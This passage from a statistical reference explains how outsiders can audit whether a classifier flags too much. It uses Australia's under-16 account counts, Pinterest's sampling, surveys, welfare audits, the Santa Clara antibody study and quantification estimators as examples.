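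Some of the restricted accounts may belong to people aged 16 or over. Snapchat warned of this in the statement that EFTM quotes, citing a government trial in which age-estimation technology was accurate only to within two to three years on average. Even a low error rate could substantially inflate the count, because users aged 16 or over far outnumber younger ones. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, put Instagram's Australian users at 16.2 million, with an estimated 4% in the affected age group. Wrongly restricting 1% of the rest would add about 155,000 accounts.

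The regulator wrote in March that it had received some submissions about people aged 16 or over losing access, but that this did not appear to be a widespread problem on any platform. It gave no number. Submissions are weak evidence of how widespread the problem is, since an adult who loses an account may pass an age check and never write to the regulator. Meta's December update did not include an error rate either, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026).

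### How officials and reporters used the totals

In *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells presented the total as evidence that the law was working. eSafety later cautioned that such figures "should not be used to make inferences about a platform's compliance". Compliance depends on whether a company has taken reasonable steps, and the total can be large even if many children keep their accounts. By March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over possible failures to keep children off, and GeekRadar reported that the investigations were still open in December.

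Snapchat's figures show how a poorly matched prevalence estimate can make an operator's enforcement look more complete than it is. The company had expected the ban to affect 440,000 users aged 13 to 15, according to Information Age. Its 415,000 restrictions amount to 94% of that number, but the parent survey implies that about 470,000 children still had Snapchat accounts afterwards. The company's estimate excluded children under 13 and presumably missed those who had given a false age.

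News reports often changed the unit from accounts to people. Information Age wrote that Meta had blocked 544,052 "Australians", but that was the number of accounts on three platforms combined. By early March, platforms had blocked more than 310,000 further accounts, and Social Media Today reported these as 310,000 children. The regulator's figure included attempts to open an account, so a child who tried repeatedly could be counted several times.

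Other reports treated flags as confirmed cases. By 30 November 2026 Meta had restricted 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that, in GeekRadar's wording, it "assessed" as belonging to people under 16. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) instead described them as accounts "belonging to those under 16", which assumes that Meta made no mistakes.

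Meta's running total also shows how a count depends on the period it covers. The June figure below comes from a news story carried by Euronext. The last column compares each count with the 505,000 children who had an Instagram account before the ban.

| Counted up to | Instagram accounts restricted | Apparent minimum share of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 330,000 | 0% |
| 30 June 2026 | 462,000 | 0% |
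| 30 November 2026 | 1,059,000 | 52% |

The 52% is not a valid minimum because it compares almost a year of restrictions with the number of children who had accounts at the start, and leaves out every account that children opened later. Some of those replaced accounts that a platform had removed. Of the children who still had an account in March and April, 8.5% told eSafety they had opened a new one after losing another.

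But more mistakes could also have contributed to the increase. Meta (2026) described using AI to search profiles for signs of age, such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. Such a system could catch more children, wrongly flag more adults, or both. Without the number of distinct people or an error rate, an outsider cannot tell how much of the increase came from each.

### A checklist for conversion

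1. Write out each figure with its unit, population, dates and definition. For example: "Instagram accounts in Australia that Meta assessed as belonging to people under 16 and restricted between December 2025 and 30 November 2026." Treat anything the source does not state as unknown.
2. Convert prevalence into the unit of the flags by multiplying the number of people in the class by the number of items each of them has.
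3. Restrict both figures to the same population. If only one of them covers a group, such as children under 13, estimate that group's size or exclude it from both.
4. For flags collected over time, add new cases to the number that existed at the start. Ask the operator how many flags are repeats.
5. Compare the survey question with the rule the classifier enforces, especially where the question concerns use and the rule concerns ownership.
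6. Use error rates in the same unit as the flags. If only a rate per item is available and any flagged item counts against a person, the rate per person lies between f and k × f.
7. Check the converted number against the size of the population. Information Age put the affected age group at 16% of Australia's 24.3 million Facebook users. That would be 3.9 million, more than all residents aged 8 to 15, so it cannot be a count of individual children of those ages.
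8. If the number of items per person is unknown, divide the flags by the number of people in the class to find the value at which every flag could be correct. Claim error only if that value is higher than any plausible one.

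## Measuring prevalence without the classifier

Matching units and definitions does not help if the prevalence figure came from the classifier. An estimate is independent only if cases were labeled without using the audited classifier's output. The classifier may help choose which cases reviewers look at, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice.

### How a classifier's decisions leak into an estimate

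The classifier most obviously influences a prevalence estimate when reviewers label only the cases it flagged. On the invented social network, they would find 80 fakes among the 400 flagged accounts and report a prevalence of 0.8% instead of 1%, because they would not see the 20 fakes that the system missed. If the system had missed 90 of the 100 fakes, they would report 0.1%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), a guide to errors in studies of medical tests, calls this partial verification bias. It also inflates measured recall, since a test seems to miss nothing if no one examines the people who tested negative.

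Seeing the flag can also sway reviewers. Suppose researchers label all 10,000 accounts but can see which ones the system flagged, and they mislabel half of the 320 falsely flagged accounts as fake. They would count 80 + 160 + 20 = 260 fakes. Prevalence would appear to be 2.6%, and the upper limit on precision, π/q, would rise from 25% to 65%.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of influence in an experiment with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes of excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and others did not. Annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly, and the model scored better when the researchers graded it against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions made annotators more confident but did not save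 them time. The task was subjective, and people would probably defer less on clear-cut cases.

The remedy is to hide the flags from reviewers and present flagged and unflagged cases in random order. Hiding the flags does not help if the definition of a true case includes the test result, a problem Pavlou and colleagues call incorporation bias. The Houston sepsis study may have had this problem.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so labels from a different model may not be independent of the classifier's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models,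 even when they came from different companies.

Switching to another provider therefore does little to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

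Neither study tested moderation classifiers. But if an auditor's model shares the audited classifier's false positives, the prevalence estimate will be too high and the classifier will look more precise than it is.

### Simple random sampling

The cleanest method is to draw cases at random from all traffic, flagged or not, and have people label them without seeing the flags. The estimate of prevalence is the share of the sample that reviewers label positive. For a 95% confidence interval of π ± h, they need to label about this many cases:

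n = 1.96² × π(1 − π)/h²

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a margin of ±0.02 percentage points, or one-fifth of the estimate, requires 3.84 × 0.000999/0.0002² ≈ 96,000 cases.

| Margin of error, relative to prevalence | Cases needed at 10% prevalence | Cases needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 138 | 15,400 |
| ±20% | 864 | 96,000 |
| ±10% | 3,457 | 384,000 |

The relative margin of error depends mainly on how many positives the sample contains, and a margin of ±20% requires roughly 90 to 100 positives. A sample of 1,000 cases at 0.1% prevalence would contain one positive on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

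An auditor who only wants to show that a classifier flags too many cases can often review far fewer, because an upper limit on prevalence is enough. If reviewers find no positives among n random cases, they can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 3/n. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of cases and reviewers find no positives in a random sample of 3,000. Prevalence is then at most about 0.1%, so at least 90% of the flags are false. If reviewers found three positives instead, the limit would rise to 0.26%, and at least 74% of the flags would still be false. Both conclusions assume that the reviewers recognise every true case.

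### Sampling risky cases more often

Labelling 96,000 cases to find 96 positives is slow and expensive. Reviewers find more positives if the auditor samples risky cases more often, which a classifier's risk scores can help identify. Positives will then be overrepresented in the sample, but the auditor knows each case's probability of selection and can correct the estimate by weighting each case by the inverse of that probability.

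Suppose a platform wants to know what share of views goes to posts that break a rule. It makes m draws, and the same post can come up more than once. For each draw, let C be the number of views the post received, p the probability of selecting it, and Y equal 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The estimate is:

estimated prevalence = [sum of (C × Y/p) over all draws]/(m × total views)

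Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. The table applies it to a platform with five posts and 1,000 views, where each post's probability of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score.

| Post | Views (C) | Risk score | Views × score | Probability per draw (p) | Breaks the rule? | C × Y/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 5% | No | 0 |
| B | 300 | 0.05 | 15 | 15% | No | 0 |
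| C | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 20% | Yes | 500 |
| D | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 30% | No | 0 |
| E | 60 | 0.50 | 30 | 30% | Yes | 200 |

Half of all draws land on post C or E, so we would estimate from the raw sample that 50% of content breaks the rule. With the correction, the average estimate is 0.20 × 500 + 0.30 × 200 = 160 violating views, or 16%. This matches the true prevalence, because posts C and E have 160 of the 1,000 views. Single samples still vary, and four draws that produced D, E, C and E would give (0 + 200 + 500 + 200)/4 = 225 violating views, or 22.5%.

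The risk scores do not have to be accurate for the estimate to be right on average. Post D, for example, has the highest score but is harmless. However, a score of zero would cause a bias that more sampling could not fix. If post C scored zero, it would never be sampled, and the estimate would average 6%.

An auditor can use the classifier's own scores to choose which cases to label, as long as every case has some chance of selection and people or an unrelated system supply the labels.

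### Pinterest's daily measurements

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

Each day, every post with at least one view receives a weight:

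weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk scores come from Pinterest's safety models. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection. Posts too new to have a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. Typical daily samples are 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 posts, depending on the policy. With the risk scores, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

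Giving the scores too much weight in sampling can widen the confidence interval. In the team's simulation, about 0.5% of the posts in a sample drawn by views alone broke the rules. Drawing by views multiplied by the risk score raised that share to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few unlikely draws dominated the estimate. Outdated scores did less harm. When the team made the scores much less informative, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

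A language model labels the selected posts. It receives each post with a description of the policy and a prompt that Pinterest's policy experts have reviewed, and returns a label with a short reason. Before a new measurement goes live, the team tests the model on a "gold set" of posts that experts have labelled. The team also compares the model's prevalence estimates with those from majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the gold-set tests in case the content or the model has changed.

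Dobi and colleagues report that the model cut costs by a factor of more than 10 and labelling delays by a factor of about 15, compared with human review alone. Labels now arrive within 24 hours instead of days or weeks, so Pinterest can measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, a companion paper by Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), reports that costs fell by a factor of 30 and delays by a factor of 10. Its baseline is three human reviews per post, which may explain the larger cost saving.

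Error rates depend heavily on the model and prompt. Tian and colleagues compared several models with a single non-expert human reviewer on a gold set of adult content. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 22.5 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, but its false positive rate was also 47.7 points higher. With a prompt meant to minimise false positives, GPT-5's false positive rate was half a point lower than the reviewer's, and its recall was 10.3 points lower.

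Error rates on a gold set do not apply to ordinary traffic, because experts fill the gold set with difficult cases and include about as many violating posts as harmless ones. Pinterest therefore estimates the model's error rates from the human-checked part of the daily sample.

The method is a good model for an independent audit, but its results are of little use to outsiders. Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations confidential. The estimates also leave out anything Pinterest blocked before someone viewed it. If a perfect classifier blocked every violating post before anyone saw it, measured prevalence would be zero, and an outsider who compared that with the flag volume would wrongly conclude that every flag was false. A fair comparison requires a prevalence estimate that includes the content the classifier removed.

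### Labelling errors when the class is rare

Labelling mistakes can distort a prevalence estimate even when the random sample is large. Dobi and colleagues warn that if prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the measured positives are false. Among a million views, 1,000 would be of violating content and 999,000 would not. A labeller that catches every violation and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would report 1,000 true positives and 999 false ones.

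The table shows how the same labeller performs at different levels of prevalence, assuming a more realistic recall of 90%.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Share of measured positives that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |

At 10% prevalence, missed cases outnumber false positives and the estimate is slightly too low. At 1%, the two errors nearly cancel. Below that, false positives outnumber missed cases, and the estimate can never fall much below 0.1%, however rare violations become. Labelling more cases would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the bias.

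A standard formula can correct the estimate if the labeller's error rates are known, but a very low false positive rate is hard to measure. By the sample-size formula above, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value requires about 15,000 cases that experts have confirmed as harmless.

False positives among the labels make prevalence look higher, which favours the operator in a test for overreach. If a classifier flags 1% of views and true prevalence is 0.1%, at least 90% of its flags are false. If label errors raised measured prevalence to 0.19%, an auditor could claim only that at least 81% are false, which is weaker but still true. The same errors would exaggerate a critic's claim that the classifier misses violations, because many of the supposedly missed cases would not be violations.

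Some of these labelling errors are disagreements about how broadly to read the policy. When Pinterest's experts examine the model's false positives, they usually find borderline material and seldom anything clearly innocent.

### Surveys

Outsiders who cannot sample a platform's traffic can survey people about their behaviour instead. Respondents then label their own behaviour, and their mistakes have the same effect as labellers' mistakes. If a behaviour is rare, wrong answers from a small share of the many people who don't engage in it can outnumber correct answers from the few who do.

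For example, in 2014, Richman, Chattha and Earnest used a large election survey to estimate how many non-citizens vote in the United States. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner argued in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that mistaken answers could account for the entire result. They imagined a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1% of the citizens, or about 19 people, mistakenly say they are non-citizens. Since around 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of the 19 would be voters. The survey would then show 13 voters among 519 apparent non-citizens, or 2.5%, even if no real non-citizen had voted.

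The real answers fit this explanation. Of the people who took the survey in both 2010 and 2012, 20 said they were citizens the first time and non-citizens the second, or about 0.1% of the roughly 18,900 citizens in the survey. According to voting records, three of these 20 voted in 2010. Another 85 people said both times that they were not citizens, and none of them had a recorded vote in 2010.

Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) responded that researchers can deal with such errors in several ways, including using separate error rates for each group and repeating questions. Repeating the question removes most mistakes, but here it leaves only 85 people. Finding no voters among 85 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, so their answers provide no evidence that non-citizens voted in 2010 but cannot rule it out.

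Some respondents give false answers on purpose or without reading the question. This is a particular problem in opt-in surveys, which recruit volunteers online, often for a reward, instead of sampling the population at random. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked participants in such a survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The share of Americans with this licence rounds to 0%, but 12% of respondents under 30 and 24% of those who identified as Hispanic said they had one.

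False answers can also distort estimates of more common behaviour. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report based on a YouGov poll in which 12% of people in England and Wales said they attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The charity withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). *No revival in sight*, from the British social research institute NatCen, puts church attendance below its pre-pandemic level. If the true share had still been 8%, false claims of attendance from just over 4% of the sample could have raised the estimate to 12%.

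Filtering out bad respondents is difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that one, matching respondents to voter files, made the estimates less accurate because it removed genuine people. An auditor can still measure the problem by adding a question like the one about submarines. If 2% of respondents claim to do something that almost nobody does, a survey estimate of 2% for another rare behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour exists at all.

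False claims of a rare behaviour inflate the prevalence estimate and can hide the fact that a classifier flags too much. People may also conceal behaviour that is embarrassing or illegal, which lowers the estimate and could lead an outsider to accuse an accurate classifier of flagging too much. For sensitive topics, an auditor may not know which effect is larger.

### Random audits by public bodies

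Some public bodies investigate a random sample of cases and publish the results. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this every year to estimate how much it overpays in welfare benefits. For its 2026 estimates, staff reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). They compared official records, interviewed claimants (mostly by telephone), and asked for evidence such as bank statements.

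DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 3.2% of benefit spending was overpaid, including 2.2% because of fraud. Overpayments affected 21% of claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. The Universal Credit sample contained 3,998 claims, so the margin of error on the 21% is only about 1.3 percentage points either way.

An outsider could use these results to check a system that flags Universal Credit claims for fraud, but only the 21% is a share of claims. The 3.2% and 2.2% are shares of money across all benefits. The 21% includes honest mistakes by claimants and officials, so it is too high as an estimate of fraud, which makes it a cautious choice for anyone trying to prove overreach.

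The main bias in the fraud estimate comes from how DWP classifies doubtful cases. It counts a case as fraud if staff suspect fraudulent intent, without the proof a court would require. Staff also generally record fraud when a claimant stops cooperating after the first contact and the department ends the claim, although some of these people may have been entitled to the money. DWP recently began removing the presumed fraud when such people reclaim Universal Credit and provide the missing evidence, which alone cut its fraud estimate for the previous year by £130 million. Reviewers can also miss cash earnings that never reach a bank account, which could make the estimate too low, but DWP expects this effect to be minimal.

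The random audit is also not fully separate from the department's other checks. Staff replace a selected claim if DWP has recently reviewed it for another reason or plans to do so. They dropped 1,275 claims on these grounds, 426 of them for Universal Credit. If a risk model chose some of those claims for the other reviews, the audit would under-represent flagged claims. Its estimate of prevalence would then be too low if flagged claims were more often fraudulent than the rest. An outside auditor should ask how many of the dropped claims the model had selected.

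### Overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists of known cases can also provide an estimate of the total. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ true cases and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂/m

Suppose journalists have identified 40 fake accounts on the invented network and a security company has identified 50, with 20 accounts on both lists. The journalists found 20 of the company's 50 fakes, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all fakes, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100, which is correct.

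The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other, but in practice some cases are easier for everyone to find. Suppose half of the 100 fakes are crude and half are sophisticated. The journalists find 60% of the crude ones and 20% of the sophisticated ones, and the company finds 80% and 20%. The lists still contain 40 and 50 accounts, but 26 now appear on both, and the estimate falls to 77. This is the method's main bias, and it is dangerous for an audit of overreach because it makes the prevalence estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out cases that neither source could ever find.

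Errors in the lists usually push the estimate up. If the journalists also listed 10 genuine accounts by mistake, and the company did not, the estimate would rise from 100 to 125. Failing to recognise that the same account is on both lists also raises the estimate, because it reduces the overlap.

The audited classifier's flags should not serve as one of the lists, and neither should a list compiled from accounts the platform removed. An outsider should also check whether the sources shared information. If the security company had started from the journalists' published list, the overlap would mostly reflect copying, and the estimate would be far too low.

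## Estimating prevalence from the classifier's own output

Surveys, random audits and hand-labelled samples take time and money. An alternative is to estimate prevalence from the flags or scores of the deployed classifier, which has already processed every case. Machine-learning researchers call this task quantification. It aims to estimate how common a class is in a set of cases, not to label each case correctly.

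### Why counting flags gives a biased estimate

The simplest method, known as "classify and count", takes the flag rate as the prevalence. It is right only if false flags and missed cases happen to cancel out:

f(1 − π) = (1 − r)π

The system on the invented social network has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. At those rates, the number of real accounts it flags equals the number of fake accounts it misses only when 13.9% of accounts are fake.

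| True prevalence | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 7.1% |
| 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 41.6% |

Counting flags overstates the prevalence of rare classes and understates that of common ones. In *LeQua@CLEF2022*, Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021) expect this method to do worse the more the class proportions differ from those in the classifier's training data.

Developers can tune a classifier so that its false positives and false negatives cancel out on the training data, but they no longer cancel once prevalence changes. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, concludes that counting flags without adjustment can work if the classifier has been tuned this way and prevalence in the new data is nearly the same. To know that the second condition holds, an auditor would already need to know the approximate prevalence in the new data.

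### The corrected count

If the error rates are known, the bias is easy to remove. The identity from the start of this reference can be rearranged as:

q = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

Solving for prevalence gives:

π = (q − f)/(r − f)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the rate expected if there were no true cases. The denominator is how much the flag rate rises as prevalence goes from 0% to 100%. On the network, (4.00 − 3.23)/(80 − 3.23) = 1%, which matches the hand count.

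Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and machine learning researchers call it adjusted classify-and-count. It produced the 2.4% estimate in the East African HIV survey. Tasche traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck.

The formula fails if r equals f, because the classifier then flags true cases and other cases at the same rate. It can also give impossible answers. *SARS-CoV-2 epidemiological trend before vaccination era*, a study of coronavirus antibodies in southern Italy, used a test with a false positive rate of 4.2%. The formula would have given a negative prevalence for any group in which fewer than 4.2% of people tested positive, and the researchers reported such results as zero.

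When prevalence π is low, the estimate is more sensitive to errors in the false positive rate f than to errors in recall r. If the assumed value of f is too low by a small amount d, the estimate of prevalence is too high by about d(1 − π)/(r − f). Assuming a value of r that is too low by d makes it too high by only about dπ/(r − f). At a prevalence of 1%, an error in f therefore shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in r.

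### Testing an operator's stated error rates

Outsiders can use the corrected count to test whether an operator's published error rates are plausible. Suppose the network announces a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its system flags 4% of accounts, so the stated rates imply a prevalence of (4 − 1)/(90 − 1) = 3.4%.

But independent researchers estimate that 1% of accounts are fake. At that prevalence, a system with the stated rates would flag 0.9% of all accounts correctly and 0.99% wrongly, for a total of 1.9%, about half of what the real system flags.

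The next step is to calculate what the false positive rate would have to be, using f = (q − rπ)/(1 − π).

| Assumed recall | False positive rate needed for a 4% flag rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 0% | 4.0% |

If 1% of accounts are fake, the true false positive rate is at least three times the 1% that the network announced, whatever the recall. The difference matters to users because the stated rates imply that 76% of flags are correct, but with a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 90%, only 22.5% are correct.

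The test should allow for uncertainty in both the researchers' estimate and the operator's figures. If the researchers' plausible range for prevalence is 0.5% to 2.5%, the operator's stated recall and false positive rate imply a flag rate between 1.4% and 3.2%, which is still below the observed 4%. If the operator's test data are compatible with a recall of 85% to 95% and a false positive rate of 0.8% to 1.2%, the implied prevalence is between 3.0% and 3.8%. This does not overlap with the researchers' range, so the contradiction remains.

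If the operator's figures contradict the researchers', the contradiction alone is not enough to identify the cause. The operator may have measured its error rates on unusually easy cases, or the researchers may have missed many fakes. One side may also define the class more broadly than the other, which could explain the contradiction without an error on either side.

An auditor can sometimes rule out a classifier's stated recall and false positive rate without an outside estimate of prevalence. As prevalence goes from 0% to 100%, the flag rate moves from the false positive rate f to the recall r, so a flag rate outside that range contradicts the stated rates. For example, the Epic sepsis model had a false positive rate of 17% per hospitalisation in Michigan. That rate cannot hold for emergency visits in Houston, where the model raised alerts in 4.9% of visits. An auditor who applied the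 Michigan rates to Houston would calculate a negative sepsis rate.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute from early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how the corrected count becomes unreliable when the class is rare. On 3 and 4 April 2020, a team based mainly at Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive.

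*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney et al., 2020) weighted its sample to match the county's population by zip code, sex and race, which raised the share of positives to 2.8%. It then corrected for the test's error rates and estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. This implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. It also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

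These conclusions depended on the test's specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The manufacturer had tried the test on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic and reported two false positives. The Stanford team tried it on another 30 and found none. Together, the samples gave a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.3% to 99.9%.

If specificity were 98.5%, a value inside that interval, the test would produce about 50 false positives among 3,330 people who had never had the virus, and the survey found 50 positives in total. The table applies the corrected count to the unweighted results, using a sensitivity of 82.8% from the team's later revision.

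| Assumed specificity | Expected false positives | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98.3% | 57 | below zero |

The team later learned that three of the manufacturer's 371 samples had tested positive, not two. With the manufacturer's specificity data alone, this one-sample correction lowers the unweighted estimate from 1.2% to 0.8%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) describes the basic dilemma as being unable to reliably separate true positives from false ones.

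The first version of the study reported confidence intervals that were too narrow. When it combined both sets of test data, it estimated a prevalence of 2.75%, with an interval of 2.0% to 3.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalysed the same scenario and got 1.9%, with an interval of 0.09% to 3.5%. In *OK, here's a hierarchical Bayesian analysis for the Santa Clara study* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman explained that the team had misapplied the delta method, an approximation that works poorly when samples are small and probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

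Bendavid and colleagues released a revised version within two weeks. They used 13 sets of test results covering 3,324 samples without antibodies, and estimated specificity was again 99.5%, now with an interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. The unweighted prevalence estimate was 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) and the weighted estimate was 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%). The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept both estimates and lowered the upper bound of the weighted interval to 4.2%.

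The dispute continued even with the larger sample. The team had pooled the 13 sets, which assumes that specificity was the same in all of them. Gelman and his colleague Bob Carpenter let it vary between sets, as it might with different laboratories or blood donors. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis in which specificity could be as low as 98.8%. At that value the corrected prevalence would be 0.4%, compared with 0.9% at the bottom of the team's range. The paper also lists two reanalyses of prevalence, with ranges of 0% to 2.1% and 0.27% to 3.21%.

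Gelman concluded that the data were consistent with the original claims but also with an infection rate near zero. He added that nobody believed the true rate was zero, since the county already had about 1,000 confirmed cases. A Johns Hopkins review, also titled *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, found that the data did not support the claim of 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case.

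The correction also doesn't adjust for who took part. The team recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements, and people who suspected they had been infected may have been more eager to sign up.

Other surveys had the same problem with specificity. *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* estimated that 0.5% of people had antibodies in March and April 2020, assuming the test never gave a false positive. The estimate fell to 0.3% at a specificity of 99.8%, and to 0.08% at a specificity of 99.6% and a slightly higher sensitivity.

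For an audit of overreach, though, the false positive rate usually matters most, and it is much easier to estimate when the class is rare. If a system flags 4% of accounts and between 0% and 1% of accounts are fake, the false positive rate must be between 3.0% and 4.0%, even though the same data provide little information about prevalence.

### Estimators that assume prior probability shift

The corrected count assumes that a classifier's error rates are the same on new cases as on the labelled test data. More elaborate methods make a similar assumption, called prior probability shift or label shift. Prevalence may change, but new fake and genuine accounts must look like earlier accounts of the same kind. Methods that use only the classifier's scores need only the distribution of scores within each class to stay the same. If those distributions change, all of these estimates can be wrong.

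#### Several classes at once

Suppose a system classifies accounts as genuine, bot or impersonator. Its developers test it on labelled accounts and make a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often it assigns each kind of account to each category.

| | Truly genuine | Truly bots | Truly impersonators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System says genuine | 96% | 20% | 30% |
| System says bot | 3% | 70% | 10% |
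| System says impersonator | 1% | 10% | 60% |

On new data, the system labels 7.3% of accounts as bots and 3.9% as impersonators. Let b and i be the true shares of bots and impersonators, so the genuine share is 1 − b − i. Each row of the matrix gives an equation:

0.073 = 0.03(1 − b − i) + 0.70b + 0.10i

0.039 = 0.01(1 − b − i) + 0.10b + 0.60i

The solution is b = 6% and i = 4%. The raw count of impersonators, 3.9%, was almost right only by luck, since 90 of every 390 accounts with that label are genuine and 60 are bots.

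In matrix notation, the observed shares equal the confusion matrix multiplied by the true shares, so multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the true shares. With two classes, this reduces to the corrected count. If the classifier treats two classes identically, the true shares have no unique solution, and if it treats them almost identically, small errors in the matrix can produce large errors in the result.

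#### The expectation-maximisation method

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that uses scores instead of flags. A score of 0.9 is meant to be a 90% probability that an account is fake, but this holds only when fakes are as common as they were in the training data. Where fakes are rarer, an account with the same score is less likely to be fake.

If the auditor knew the new prevalence, they could use it to adjust every score, and the average of the adjusted scores would be the prevalence. The method starts with a guess at the prevalence, adjusts the scores, and uses their average as the next guess, repeating until the estimate stops changing.

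Suppose a classifier gives only three scores, and its developers trained it on data in which half of the accounts were fake. An auditor applies it to 1,000 new accounts, not knowing that 100 of them are fake.

| Score | Share of fake accounts with this score | Share of genuine accounts with this score | New accounts with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 8% | 144 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 200 |
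| 0.1 | 8% | 72% | 656 |

The average score of the new accounts is 29.5%, which serves as the first estimate. To adjust a score s for an estimated prevalence π, the auditor converts it to odds:

adjusted odds = [s/(1 − s)] × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the prevalence in the training data, which is 50% in this example, so the last factor equals 1. For a score of 0.9, the adjusted odds are 9 × 0.295/0.705 = 3.77, which is a probability of 3.77/4.77 = 79%.

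| Score | Adjusted probability | Accounts | Expected fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79% | 144 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 200 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 656 | 29 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 202 |

The new estimate is 202/1,000, or 20.2%. Further rounds give 15.8%, 13.6% and 12.3%, and the estimate eventually settles at the correct 10%.

The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, shows that this estimate is unique if at least one observed score is more likely in one class than in the other. The estimate can be exactly 0% or 100%, so an estimate of zero from a small sample does not prove that the class is absent.

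The method needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If the classifier scored the top group 0.95 instead of 0.9, the ranking of accounts would not change, but the estimate would settle at 15.7% instead of 10%.

#### Matching the score distribution

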